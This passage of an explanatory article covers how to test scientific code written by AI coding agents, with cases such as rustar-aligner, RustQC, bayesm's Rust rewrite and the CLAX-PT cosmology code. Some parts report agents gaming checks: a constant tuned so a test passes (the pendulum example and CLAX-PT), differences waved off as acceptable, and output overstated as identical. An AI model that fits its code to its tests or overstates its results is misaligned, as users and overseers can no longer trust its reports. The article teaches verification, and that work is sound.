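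Excluding ties is reasonable if the reference program chooses among them at random. The field report describes STAR's choice as legitimately random, but STAR's author had explained years earlier that the order of equally good alignments is "quasi-random" but fully reproducible with the same index (Dobin, 2016, *Primary alignment and --outSAMmultNmax flag*), and had confirmed that the default selection is deterministic (Dobin, 2018, *Is STAR deterministic?*). A later version of rustar-aligner reproduces STAR's choice under the default setting, according to scverse's *Migrating from STAR*, so the developers had excused a difference they could have removed. Running STAR twice on the same file and comparing the results would have shown in minutes that the choice isn't random by default, and it is a good test of any difference that someone explains as random.

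The published figures for the paired result are also inconsistent. scverse states 99.883 per cent agreement, but its count of 16,284 matches out of 16,306 gives 99.865 per cent. The count is probably out of date, because scverse lists 99.865 per cent for an earlier version. The stated percentage would mean 19 mismatches instead of 22. This difference does not affect any important conclusion, but a reader can check a percentage against its counts in seconds.

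More serious errors appeared when the developers put rustar-aligner into nf-core/rnaseq, a widely used pipeline in which one program's output is the next program's input. rustar-aligner put some unaligned reads in the wrong category. It also got the quality scores wrong. Text files store each score as a character whose code is the score plus 33, but the binary alignment format stores the score itself. rustar-aligner did not subtract the 33, which doubled the reported average quality. It also dropped information about paired reads from one output file, which made another program's estimates of gene activity worse.

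None of these three faults affected the five fields compared, so those fields could have agreed 100 per cent with all three faults still present. Whoever chooses the quantities to compare has to guess which parts of the output matter. Running the next program in the chain tests that guess, because that program reads all the parts of the output it needs.

### Fifteen quality-control tools in one

Ewels's *Introducing RustQC* (2026) describes how Claude Code rewrote one quality-control tool for RNA data while he was at lunch. By the end of that weekend he had a working beta of RustQC that covered 15 tools. Getting its output to match that of the original tools took another month.

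The faults were mostly small differences in numbers or formatting, and crashes were rare. The agent tended to call these differences acceptable and fixed them only after Ewels argued that they mattered. This is the practical reason to set a fixed numerical tolerance in the test harness. Ewels's harness ran the whole nf-core/rnaseq pipeline with the old tools and then with RustQC, and flagged any change in a value, column, header or file name.

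Some faults were still present in the first release, on 1 April 2026, whose notes described the output as numerically identical to that of the original tools. Seqera's *rustqc 0.2.1* (2026), the program's change log, lists two corrections to the output the next day, one to a summary of gene counts and the other to a histogram of the distances between paired reads. A change to how the program checks for duplicates followed a week later.

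Such documentation may also call results "identical" when they are only nearly so. One of the 15 tools, preseq, uses random numbers to estimate how much more a laboratory would learn by sequencing a sample further. RustQC gets those numbers from the same C++ library, so it can draw the same ones. Seqera's *Preseq* describes the result on Linux as byte-identical, but also reports that 24 of 10,001 rows differed on a large dataset. In one row the values were 900,745.5 and 900,745.0, a difference that doesn't matter scientifically but would fail an automated test for identical bytes. On macOS, where the library draws the numbers by another method, the results can differ from the Linux ones by up to 1.8 per cent. As with the NMR scripts, a tester has to treat the operating system as an input.

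RustQC's best-known claim is that it runs more than 60 times faster than the older tools. In Seqera's *Benchmark Details*, RustQC took 14 minutes 54 seconds on a human dataset of about 186 million reads, while the older tools' times added up to 15 hours 34 minutes. But pipelines usually run some of these tools at the same time, so the actual wait is shorter than that total. The total also includes 9 hours 45 minutes for a single calculation, TIN, which estimates how badly the RNA has degraded. nf-core/rnaseq turns off both TIN and preseq by default because they fail so often. The speedup therefore depends on which tools the user was running before and whether they ran at the same time.

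| Previous set-up | Time with the old tools | Speedup with RustQC |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, one after another | 15 h 34 min | 63 |
| All tools at the same time | at least 9 h 45 min | at least 39 |
| Default tools, one after another | about 5 h 10 min | 21 |
| Default tools at the same time | at least 2 h 14 min | at least 9 |

All four rows show large improvements, and RustQC's time includes TIN and preseq in each. The total in the first row is most relevant to someone who pays for each tool's computing time, while the second or fourth row is more relevant to a scientist waiting for results. RustQC also reduced disk traffic from 2.5 to 0.1 terabytes, because it reads the input file once and doesn't write the intermediate files that the old tools produced.

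### Why small and synthetic data mislead

Seqera published comparisons of RustQC with RSeQC, a set of older quality-control tools, on two datasets. On the smaller one, which has 52,839 records, RustQC matched RSeQC in every summary figure that Seqera's *RSeQC* reports for two calculations. On the larger one, which has 186 million reads, the two programs gave different answers for the same calculations, so the smaller dataset alone would have given a false impression.

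| Quantity | Small: RSeQC | Small: RustQC | Large: RSeQC | Large: RustQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reads whose strand is unclear | 0.0775 | 0.0775 | 0.0670 | 0.1052 |
| Mean TIN score | 52.7514 | 52.7514 | 70.193 | 70.208 |

The first difference is that RustQC's figure is 57 per cent higher than RSeQC's. By default, RSeQC examines only 200,000 reads. The small file has fewer records than that, so both programs read all of it. In the large file, the reads RSeQC examines come mostly from the first few chromosomes, while RustQC reads everything. Both programs still reach the same conclusion about how the laboratory prepared the sample. A tester can check Seqera's explanation by raising RSeQC's sample size until it covers the whole file. If the explanation is right, the two figures should converge.

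The mean TIN scores from RustQC and RSeQC differ by only 0.015, but Seqera notes larger differences for individual transcripts, because the two programs count coverage differently. RustQC also reports one score per gene, whereas RSeQC reports one per transcript. Somebody who only wants to know whether a sample has degraded can use either program, but their scores for individual transcripts aren't interchangeable.

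Synthetic data can exaggerate a gain in speed. Shringarpure tried changes to hifiasm on a synthetic genome of 12 million bases, then tested the promising ones on held-out data from a synthetic genome of 200 million bases. The best version cut the running time on the held-out data from 816.9 seconds to 612.0, or 25.1 per cent. On real reads from human chromosome 20, it cut the time from 734.8 seconds to 626.6, or only 14.7 per cent.

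The field report doesn't establish why the gain shrank. Some of the changes were shortcuts for common cases, which probably arise less often in real reads. Selection may also have contributed, because Shringarpure tested several versions on the 200-million-base data and reported the best, which favours a version that happens to suit those data. The human reads give a better estimate of the gain for users, although one chromosome from one person is still a narrow test.

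The size of the development data can affect the code as well as the measurement. Some of the agent's early proposals fixed the size of data structures to fit the 12-million-base genome. Code like that may be fast and correct in every test the agent runs, then fail on a larger genome.

Code needs testing on real data even after careful checking. Henriksson had agents audit translated packages file by file, and each file had to pass two consecutive audits without complaint. This took about four days for one of the largest packages. Tests on real data still revealed errors the audits had missed.

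### How much a sample of matches can prove

A mismatch rate that sounds negligible can affect a great deal of data. rustar-aligner's rate on paired yeast reads was 100 − 99.883, or 0.117 per cent. If the same rate applied to a dataset the size of Seqera's, the number of reads with a different alignment would be

0.00117 × 186,000,000 ≈ 218,000.

Whether that matters depends on where the reads fall. If they were spread evenly over 20,000 genes, each gene would have about 11 of them, out of an average of about 9,300 reads, which would hardly affect a study of gene activity. If most of them came from one family of similar genes, they could create a false difference between patients. The tester should therefore sort the mismatches by gene instead of only counting them.

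The estimate is also rough because it comes from about 19 mismatches, and chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 130,000 and 340,000. The bigger uncertainty is whether yeast is a good guide to humans. Most yeast genes are a single unbroken stretch of DNA, while most human genes are in pieces with long gaps between them. Aligning reads across those gaps is the hard part of what STAR does, and few yeast reads require it. A laboratory that works with human samples should run both aligners on some of those samples before relying on the yeast result.

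MHCflurry's test had no failures at all, but this doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the new version gives a wrong answer with probability p, and the tester picks n cases at random. The chance that all of them agree is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

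(1 − p)³¹⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0095.

After 315 clean comparisons, the true failure rate could still be nearly 1 per cent. This follows from the rule of three, which says that after n successes and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Showing that fewer than one prediction in 10,000 is wrong therefore takes about 30,000 clean comparisons. That is often practical, since a computer can run both programs and compare the results overnight.

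The rule assumes random, independent cases, and MHCflurry's 315 may be neither. Its developers put together a small validation set, and combinations that share an allele are likely to succeed or fail together, so the evidence is weaker than the rule suggests. But the rule also doesn't account for what the tester knows about the code. A neural network applies the same operations to every input, so a wrong default would probably change many predictions at once, and 315 cases would very likely catch it. The rule is a better guide to faults that affect only unusual inputs. To find those, a tester should deliberately add unusual cases, such as the longest and shortest fragments the program accepts.

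### When the reference program is wrong

Equivalence testing measures whether two programs agree, so a perfect copy of a faulty program passes. If an agent had rewritten the NMR scripts and the new version still took files in whatever order the system listed them, it would have matched the old one on every computer, including those where both were wrong.

Agents often work from the reference program's source code, which makes shared mistakes more likely. According to Seqera, the agents that wrote RustQC had the source of every tool it replaces. This helped them match undocumented behaviour, but it could also have led them to copy faults. Agreement between RustQC and those tools is therefore mainly evidence that the agents copied them accurately. Agreement between the nine seismic packages in Hatton and Roberts's experiment would have been some evidence that the answer was right, because the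 packages came from separate teams.

A difference between the programs can also reveal a fault in the established one, if the tester doesn't assume that the new program is wrong. In four alignments of paired yeast reads, rustar-aligner found a better-scoring position than STAR. For one read, rustar-aligner's position had no mismatched letters, while STAR's had six. scverse decided to keep these differences. The number of mismatched letters showed which position was better because it doesn't depend on which program found the position. Without such independent evidence, a comparison can show that two programs disagree but not which one is right.

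It is sometimes better for the new program to reproduce a known fault in the reference than to correct it. Researchers who have processed half their samples with the old program could find a false difference between the two halves if they switch to a corrected one. In that case it is safer to reproduce the fault by default, document it and offer the correction as an option. A new study should use the correction from the start.

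The method also can't test anything that the reference program doesn't do. For example, agents successfully rewrote the statistics package bayesm, but the new sampling methods they added were faulty at first, and the original package had no equivalent to compare them with.

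## Testing code when there is no established program to compare with

The original bayesm package did not include the new sampling methods, but its older methods should give the same answers on the same data. Comparing the average results of the old and new methods missed two faults, which other checks later exposed. A program that solves a new equation or fits a new statistical model may have no older method to compare with. The tester then needs to check the output against something else known about the answer, and each kind of check misses certain faults.

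| What the tester knows | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The exact answer to a simple case | Most faults that affect that case | Faults in terms that vanish in the simple case |
| An answer chosen in advance, with the problem altered to fit | Mistakes in how the code solves its equations | An equation that was wrong from the start |
| A total that must stay constant | Leaks, double counting, wrong boundaries | Errors in speed or position |
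| How the output must respond to a change of input | Wrong signs, broken symmetry, mixed units | Faults that affect both runs alike |
| The values behind a simulated dataset | Bias and false confidence in a statistical fit | A model that doesn't describe the real data |

### Choosing the answer first

The formula for the cooling rod is an exact solution, and comparing a program with an exact solution is the most direct test. But few complicated equations have exact solutions, and the solutions that exist are often too simple to test the whole program. *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) gives the example of Couette flow, in which a fluid fills the gap between two plates and one plate slides. The fluid's speed rises in a straight line from one plate to the other, so its second derivative is zero. Viscosity enters the equation through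 that second derivative, so a program could use ten times the correct viscosity and still give the right answer.

The method of manufactured solutions avoids this by working backwards. The tester chooses an answer, then changes the problem so that the answer is correct. Suppose the rod's diffusivity rises with its temperature, so that the earlier formula no longer applies. In convenient units, for a rod that runs from x = 0 to x = 1, the equation is

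∂u/∂t = ∂/∂x[(1 + u) ∂u/∂x] + s,

where s is heat supplied along the rod, normally zero. The test then has six steps:

1. Choose a smooth solution that makes every term in the equation matter, such as u = e^(x−t).
2. Derive the source term by putting that solution into the equation. The left side is −e^(x−t), and the conduction term is e^(x−t) + 2e^(2(x−t)), so s must be −2e^(x−t) − 2e^(2(x−t)).
3. Give the program this source, and take the starting temperatures and the temperatures at the two ends from the chosen solution.
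4. Run the program on successively finer grids.
5. On each grid, measure the error, for example as the largest difference between the output and e^(x−t).
6. Compute the observed order of accuracy, p = log(e₁/e₂)/log(r), and compare it with the order the method should have.

Here e₁ is the error on the coarser grid, e₂ is the error on the finer one, and r is the refinement ratio, which is 2 if the spacing halves. The test checks only whether the code solves its equation, so it doesn't matter that no real rod would behave like e^(x−t). For longer equations, Roy recommends symbolic algebra software for the second step.

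The order says how quickly the error shrinks. In a second-order method it shrinks with the square of the spacing, so halving the spacing should cut the error to a quarter. Suppose two programs both use second-order methods and give these errors:

| Spacing | Program A: error | Observed order | Program B: error | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.004 | | 0.004 | |
| h/2 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.002 | 1 |
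| h/4 | 0.00025 | 2 | 0.001 | 1 |

For program A, log(0.004/0.001)/log(2) is 2, as it should be. Program B has a fault, but nobody would see it in a plot, because an error of 0.001 is smaller than the width of the plotted line. Nobody would suspect it from the trend either, since the error keeps shrinking.

The rod program with the wrong spacing behaves like program B. Its mistake of one gap matters less as the number of gaps grows. When the middle of the rod should be at 50 degrees, the error is about 3.5 degrees with 20 gaps, 1.7 with 40 and 0.87 with 80, which is order 1. If αΔt/Δx² stays at 0.25, the correct code would give errors of about 0.036, 0.009 and 0.002, which is order 2. A tester who checked only that finer grids gave better answers would pass the faulty program. Roy therefore ranks the order test as more rigorous than asking an expert, measuring the size of the error, or checking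 that the error shrinks.

*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, states that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. Roy applied the method to two programs for supersonic gas flow, using five grids from 9×9 to 129×129 points. Both programs were close to second-order accurate, as designed.

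### When the order test misleads

The tester has to know which order to expect, because a correct program can have a low order, and the order can differ between parts of one program. In *FrFNO* (2026), a solver that used a first-order method for the flow term gave an order close to 1, as it should, and gave 2.000 when only diffusion was switched on. The code in *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) is second-order in space but first-order in time. If the tester halves both the spacing and the time step of such a program, the error from the time steps only halves, and the observed order falls towards 1 even though the code is right. Cutting the time step to a quarter whenever the spacing is halved would give 2.

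A test can also fail because of the chosen solution. *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes a test of a flow solver in which one choice of exponent in the manufactured solution gave an observed order of −0.06, so the error grew slightly as the grid became finer. The final test gave an order of 1.99 on the finest pair of grids. Many solvers approach their answer by repeated correction, so stopping early adds another error. Roy advises keeping that error at least 100 times smaller than the one under test.

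A program can also pass a manufactured-solution test and still be wrong. The graphene reactor's code left the gas density out of one term. If the agent that wrote the code also derived the source term, it would probably start from the same wrong equation, and the program would then solve that equation with the expected order of accuracy. Somebody other than the agent should copy out the published equation, and the source term should be derived from that copy. Manufactured solutions also work poorly for shock waves and other sudden jumps, which Roy called an open research problem in 2004, and they don't show whether a program is slow or crashes easily.

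Some programs have no way to accept a source term. This used to be an obstacle because the tester had to change the code to add one, but a vibe coder can ask the agent to do it. Refining the grid without a known solution is even easier, but it is a much weaker test. As *FrFNO* points out, it shows only that the program settles on an answer, so the faulty reactor could still settle on the wrong amount of methane. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026), which uses equation solvers to train language models, checks those solvers with both methods.

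*MOOSEnger* (2026) applies this method to an AI agent. The agent, also called MOOSEnger, writes input files for MOOSE, a framework for engineering simulations, and its developers tested it on ten problems with manufactured solutions. MOOSE supplies the solver, so the test mainly checks whether the agent described the right problem, including the materials, boundary conditions and source. An input file with a mistake in any of these can run without errors and still fail the test.

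### Totals that stay constant and runs that must agree

Conservation laws are easier to test. If the rod is insulated at both ends, the total heat in it can't change, so the tester compares the sum of the temperatures at the start with the sum at the end. A program fails if it lets heat leak out at the ends. It also fails if it overwrites each temperature before using the old value to update the neighbouring point, a common mistake when code updates a list in place.

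The program with the wrong spacing passes this check perfectly because, although it moves heat too fast, every unit that leaves one point arrives at the next. Some methods also conserve a total by design, so passing the check reveals little about the rest of the code. *A global mass-preserving numerical method for low-Mach-number real-gas flows in closed systems* (2026) describes such a method for gas in a sealed space. The paper uses manufactured solutions to test what conservation of mass can't, such as whether the pressure and the motion of the gas affect each other correctly.

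Metamorphic testing compares two runs of the same program. The tester picks a change in the input whose effect on the output they can predict, even though they know neither output in advance. Doubling the rod's starting temperatures, one of the quick checks for common faults, is an example. A more thorough tester writes down several such relations and has a test harness try them on hundreds of random inputs. For the rod, the list might include these:

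- Reversing the starting temperatures from left to right should reverse the result.
- Adding 10 degrees everywhere, including the ice water, should add 10 degrees to every later temperature.
- Two runs of one minute, the second starting where the first stopped, should match one run of two minutes.
- A rod twice as long should take four times as long to cool.

The in-place mistake breaks the first of these, because the program sweeps along the rod in one direction. The wrong spacing breaks none of them, because both runs in each comparison cool too fast by the same factor and so still agree. Exposing it requires two runs with different numbers of grid points. With 20 gaps the program gives 46.5 degrees and with 40 it gives 48.3, where a correct program's answers would differ by about 0.03. Varying the relations is therefore more useful than adding more of the same kind.

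### A physics calculation with published divergences

Theoretical physics has unusually strict relations of this kind, and Erik Lundstrum, a physicist at Columbia University, used them to check code written by Claude. *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) describes a strategy of dividing a calculation into small pieces, testing each piece on cases with known results, and then testing the whole. These tests allowed Lundstrum to leave much of the code unread.

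The hardest of these calculations concerns kaons, short-lived particles whose decays reveal a slight difference between matter and antimatter. Physicists simulate part of the effect on a grid and calculate another part with formulas. The two parts use different conventions for removing infinite quantities, so physicists need conversion factors to combine them. *Two-loop RI/SMOM-MS matching factors for the renormalization of bi-local operators* (Lundstrum, 2026) calculates factors that the simulations lacked. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote all the code under close supervision.

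In simplified form, such a calculation produces an expression like

A/ε² + B/ε + C,

where ε is a small number that the physicist finally takes to zero. The first two terms then grow without limit. These are the divergences, and a standard procedure removes them. C is the finite part that remains, and it determines the conversion factor.

Theory tightly restricts the divergences. They must not depend on ξ, an arbitrary setting in the equations, once the physicist has accounted for one known contribution. Simpler calculations fix the value of A. The new results for B matched those published in earlier papers.

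In an earlier, simpler calculation, every global check of this type exposed mistakes. Lundstrum attributes them all to wrong assumptions Claude made when the instructions were too loose, such as treating the same mathematical object by different rules in different steps. Once the mistakes were fixed, the results agreed at the first comparison with those of a collaborator who had worked without Claude. In the kaon calculation, a check on how the result grows with the charm quark's mass revealed that Claude had used two notations for that mass.

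But matching the published divergences does not test C. If the code added 1 to every value of C, A and B would stay the same and all the checks on them would still pass. Yet C is the part people will use. At settings typical of the simulations, the new terms change the combined conversion factor by between −13 and +17 per cent.

Lundstrum therefore checked the finite parts separately. With the momentum of the incoming particles set to zero, the code exactly reproduced finite results from an earlier paper. With momentum included, some of the integrals have no formula, so Lundstrum tested a limiting case. As the charm quark's mass grows, the result should approach the one for zero momentum, and it did, within the numerical error. This kind of test can also expose constants that an agent has fitted to its tests. The test went up to a ratio of squared mass to squared momentum scale of 150, but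 the simulations use ratios between about 0.19 and 1.13, for which there was no published result to compare with. The test could therefore have missed a mistake in a term that shrinks as the mass grows.

Lundstrum later gave the instructions and code from the first calculation to a fresh agent, which applied them to a rare type of nuclear decay. The work took a few hours, and the divergences matched published ones on the first attempt. Lundstrum reports no other comparison with earlier work for this calculation, so its finite parts have less support than those of the other two calculations.

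### Simulated data for statistical programs

A tester can also plant a known answer in the data and check whether the program finds it. HelixForge does this with mutations, and proteomics programs do something similar with deliberately false proteins to estimate their false discovery rate. The method needs more care with statistical programs, because their correct output is a range of plausible values.

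A Bayesian program starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each parameter value is before anyone sees the data. It combines the prior with the data to get the posterior, the updated distribution. The posterior usually can't be written as a formula, so the program uses a sampler, which draws thousands of random parameter values from it.

The obvious test is to simulate data from a known value and see whether the posterior lands near it. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, show how one such trial can mislead. Suppose the true value is 0, the prior and the measurement error both have a variance of 1, and an unlucky measurement comes out at 2.1. The correct posterior is centred on 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the truth is 1.5 standard deviations away. A faulty program that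 uses variances of 10 gives the same centre but a standard deviation of 2.24, which puts the truth only 0.5 standard deviations away. On this trial the faulty program looks better. (The paper prints the two widths as 0.5 and 5, which are the variances.)

Simulation-based calibration replaces the single trial with hundreds:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior, and call it the true value.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
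3. Run the program on the dataset and collect, say, 99 draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many draws are below the true value. This count is the rank, a number from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat the whole procedure several hundred times and check that the ranks are uniform, meaning that each is about equally common.

*Simulation-Based Calibration*, part of the guide to the widely used statistics program Stan, works through an example with four draws. The true value is 1.01 and the draws are 1.07, −0.32, −0.99 and 1.51. Two of the draws are lower than the true value, so its rank is 2. If the program is right, the true value and the draws come from the same distribution for any given dataset. The true value is then equally likely to fall in any position among the draws, so the ranks should be uniform across repeated simulations.

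The shape of the plot gives a clue to the fault. A hump in the middle means that the posteriors are too wide, as in the program with variances of 10. Peaks at both ends mean that the posteriors are too narrow or that successive draws are too similar. Testers usually keep only some of the draws to reduce that similarity. A slope means bias. Some unevenness is normal. With 500 ranks in 20 bins, each bin should hold about 25, and chance typically moves that count by about 5, so a bin with 45 would need an explanation.

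In its usual form, simulation-based calibration will pass a program that ignores the data and returns the prior, because the true value also came from the prior. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, catch this error by also ranking the likelihood, which measures how well a parameter value explains the data. The true value usually explains its own dataset better than random draws from the prior do, so with such a program its likelihood will rank too high too often.

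The test also can't show whether real data follow the model, because the simulated data follow it exactly. A failure doesn't show whether the fault is in the simulator, the model or the sampler. If one agent writes both the simulator and the model, it may make the same mistake in each, and the ranks will still be uniform. The method draws its datasets from across the whole prior, so few of them may resemble the user's own. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose a version that tests the program near the observed data.

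The usual reason for skipping these checks is computing time. If one fit takes ten minutes, 500 fits take about 83 hours on a single processor. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) treats the single trial and full calibration as two ends of a spectrum, so someone with a slow program can run a few dozen fits, though these will catch only the larger faults.

### bayesm and its extensions

The bayesm package, which Peter Rossi first published in 2005, fits Bayesian models of how people choose between products. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had GPT-5.2 rewrite it in Rust. They describe the work in the field report by Li and colleagues. They gave the agent little guidance, often just the word "continue", and spent less than five hours of their own time on the rewrite.

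Bai and Ho had a reference program for this first part. Because samplers are random, they compared averages. For each parameter describing the whole population, they divided the difference between the two programs' averages by the posterior's standard deviation, and counted anything above 0.25 as a failure. Their main test used choices that 332 people had made between digital cameras. The rewrite passed and ran between 2.3 and 9.5 times faster. But in the single-threaded runs, the largest difference rose from 0.177 with 100,000 draws to 0.237 with 200,000, when more draws should normally bring two correct samplers closer together. One pair of runs can't separate a fault from chance, but a result that close to the limit was a good reason to do a third run.

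Then the agents added two extensions, and both were wrong at first.

One extension added two new samplers to the package, HMC and NUTS, which use the slope of the posterior to take longer steps. Bai and Ho tried them on simulated choice data with four coefficients and then eight. The averages were within 0.1 standard deviations of the old sampler's, and the convergence diagnostics, which check whether a sampler has run long enough to settle, also passed. NUTS was about 1.4 times as efficient as the old sampler, and the extension looked finished.

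Neither sampler converged on a second model, which was for count data. One diagnostic, R-hat, compares chains of draws and should be below 1.01, but for NUTS it was 1.018. Another, effective sample size, estimates how many independent draws would give the same precision as the output, and should be above 400. It was 224 for NUTS, and for some parameters under HMC it was about 3.6 times the actual number of draws.

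The cause was an inverted scaling matrix. The samplers need each parameter's variance to take large steps where the posterior is wide and small ones where it is narrow, but the code returned one divided by the variance. If two parameters have standard deviations of 9 and 1, the scales should be 81 and 1, but this code would give 1/81 and 1. In the count model, the parameter whose posterior was about nine times as wide as the others' hardly moved during the run, while the others bounced from side to side.

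The fault had not shown up in the choice model because all its parameters had similar variances. If every variance is 4, the code returns 1/4 for each, and the sampler compensates by adjusting its overall step size. Bai and Ho confirmed the diagnosis by plotting the learned scales against the true variances. They also switched the learned scales off, which let NUTS take steps about 30 times larger. Tests of a new sampler should include a model whose parameters differ greatly in scale.

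Another fault in NUTS, in how it built the path for each step, biased a covariance in the choice model. The comparison of averages couldn't detect this because it covered only the population means. The convergence diagnostics also passed, since a sampler can converge to a wrong answer. Simulation-based calibration revealed the fault through a sloped plot of ranks.

The other extension did have an original to compare with. It was a rewrite of bayesm.HART, which uses decision trees to predict people's preferences from their characteristics. On data from 946 bank customers, the two programs' predictions had a correlation of 0.991, and the new version captured most of the difference between the main groups of customers (1.91, against 2.10 in the original). But the averages of 11 of the 14 coefficients differed by more than 0.25 standard deviations, one of them by 1.20.

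Correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale, so it can't show that two sets of numbers are equal. If the right answers are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a program gives 3, 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is exactly 1 even though every answer is wrong. In HART, the original shrinks each coefficient's tree effects towards zero by an amount that depends on that coefficient's scale. The agents had replaced this rule with one fixed constant for all coefficients. Bai and Ho tried larger and smaller constants, different random seeds and more trees, which changed the number of mismatched coefficients but never brought it to zero.

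| Defect | Check that exposed it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted scaling matrix | Convergence diagnostics on a second model | Worst R-hat 1.071 | 1.001 |
| Faulty NUTS path | Simulation-based calibration | Sloping ranks for a covariance | Ranks consistent with uniform |
| Fixed constant in HART | Comparing each coefficient with the original | 11 of 14 outside the tolerance | No new count published |
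| Matrix rebuilt at every step in HART | Timing with different numbers of columns | 3.6 times slower than the original | 2.6 times faster |

The R-hat figures exaggerate the first improvement a little, because the corrected version ran much longer. The corrected samplers' averages for the count model now agree with the old sampler's to within 0.10 standard deviations, which is more convincing. Bai and Ho also ran 500 to 1,000 calibration trials per model on the corrected samplers, and the ranks were consistent with a uniform distribution.

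The evidence for the HART correction is weaker. Bai and Ho report that changing the old constant no longer affects the results. This shows that the program has stopped using the constant, but not that the new rule matches the original's. Calibration can't show that it does either unless the simulator uses the original's prior, because a sampler with the wrong prior passes when the simulated data come from that prior. Before relying on the new HART code, a user should rerun the bank example and count how many of the 14 coefficients still differ.

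## Code that passes its tests for the wrong reason

The fixed constant in HART left 11 coefficients outside the tolerance, so a comparison exposed it. A constant is much harder to notice if an agent chose it to make the comparison pass. A pendulum shows how this happens. The usual formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing out and back is

T₀ = 2π√(L/g),

where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is accurate only for small swings, because wide ones take longer. If someone releases the pendulum at an angle θ, measured in radians, the true period is

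T = T₀ (1 + θ²/16 + 11θ⁴/3072 + …).

Suppose an agent's program calculates a pendulum's period with the small-angle formula, and the test uses a pendulum released at 30 degrees. The program's period is 1.7 per cent too short. Instead of adding the missing effect of swing size, the agent multiplies the answer by 1.0174, and the test passes.

| Release angle | True period ÷ T₀ | Program's period ÷ T₀ | Error |
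|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 1.0005 | 1.0174 | 1.7% too long |
| 30° | 1.0174 | 1.0174 | none |
| 60° | 1.0732 | 1.0174 | 5% too short |
| 90° | 1.1803 | 1.0174 | 14% too short |

More tests would not necessarily expose the error. The program passes for a pendulum of any length released at 30 degrees, because the true period and the program's are both proportional to the square root of the length. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, it also passes at 25 and 35 degrees. The most revealing test is a limiting-case test, which pushes an input to an extreme where theory fixes the answer. As the swing shrinks towards zero, the simple formula becomes exact, so the ratio must approach 1, but the program gives 1.0174 however small the swing.

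### Building CLAX-PT

An agent did much the same thing in a cosmology project in April 2026. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes how a physicist supervised Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus models, while it built the program CLAX-PT. The study aimed to record what the supervisor had to do and what the agent managed alone.

CLAX-PT predicts the power spectrum of galaxies, which describes how strongly they cluster at each scale. Cosmologists fit such predictions to surveys to work out the properties of the universe, and a 1 per cent error in the prediction can bias the result. The reference program was CLASS-PT, an established code written in C. The new version uses JAX, a Python library that can calculate how a prediction changes with each input, which makes fitting faster. CLAX-PT took 57 sessions over 12 working days to write and is about 2,100 lines long.

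Nguyen set up the supervision before the agent wrote any code, borrowing much of it from Carlini's compiler project. The tests came first and compared every function's output with that of CLASS-PT. In each new session, the agent had a change log of what it had tried in earlier ones. Nguyen also banned "fudge factors", meaning corrections tuned to make a test pass, and required the agent to test the program with several sets of cosmological parameters.

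Nguyen documented 15 issues. By the paper's count, the agent resolved ten alone, the physicist sped up two more by noticing that a number was the wrong size, and three needed the physicist's judgement. The routine faults included a matrix stored in the wrong order and a grid with the wrong spacing. In each case a test showed a clear discrepancy, and the agent compared intermediate values with the reference until it found the cause.

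Nine is a fairer count than ten, because the paper's own list includes the introduction of a faulty constant that the physicist later had to remove. The development log doesn't record who proposed each fix, so the division of credit depends on the supervisor's memory, checked against the agent's review of its session logs.

### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong structure

After 24 sessions, three of the nine spectra matched CLASS-PT to within 1 per cent, but the other six were off by 8 to 86 per cent. These six describe clustering as it appears in a survey. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, but the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes the redshift, so the map is distorted along the line of sight. Cosmologists summarise the distortion with three weighted averages over direction, called the monopole, quadrupole and hexadecapole. CLAX-PT calculates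 all three for both matter and galaxies.

The trouble came from a small ripple in the power spectrum, left by sound waves in the early universe. Matter has moved since then and blurred the ripple. The program represents the blurring by multiplying the ripple by

e^(−k²Σ²),

where k is larger for smaller scales and Σ² sets the strength of the blurring. The agent's code treated Σ² as the same in every direction, which allowed it to work out the averages over direction in advance. But in a survey's map the blurring is stronger along the line of sight. Let μ be the cosine of the angle to the line of sight and f the rate at which cosmic structure is growing. Then the strength is

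Σ²(μ) = [1 + f(2 + f)μ²] Σ² + f²μ²(μ² − 1) δΣ²,

where δΣ² is a second blurring term. Across the line of sight, μ is 0 and the formula gives Σ². Along it, μ is 1 and the formula gives (1 + f)²Σ². If f is 0.7, about right for the redshift in Nguyen's published comparison, that is 2.9 times as much. At a scale where k²Σ² is 0.5, the ripple is multiplied by 0.61 across the line of sight and by 0.24 along it. No fixed set of averages can reproduce this, because the pattern changes with both k and f.

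The agent spent 33 sessions trying to make the fixed averages work. It adjusted coefficients, added terms and compared its matrices with the reference, and each change improved one spectrum while making another worse. The change log kept it from trying the same coefficient twice, but didn't show that every attempt relied on the same wrong assumption.

The agent already had the information it needed, because in the first sessions it had read the CLASS-PT source unprompted and found two branches, a simple one that blurs equally in all directions and a fuller one whose blurring depends on direction. It copied the simple one, which was reasonable because the fuller branch also handles a geometric correction that the tests didn't require.

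The physicist first tried a general prompt, telling the agent that its structure might be wrong and asking whether it could represent the physics at all. The agent defended its design and went back to adjusting coefficients. When the physicist then told it that the blurring depends on direction, the agent recognised the fuller branch as the relevant one and rebuilt the calculation in a single session. The new code calculates the spectrum at a series of angles and averages the results numerically. The errors fell to between 1 and 2 per cent, and four of the six spectra were immediately within 1 per cent.

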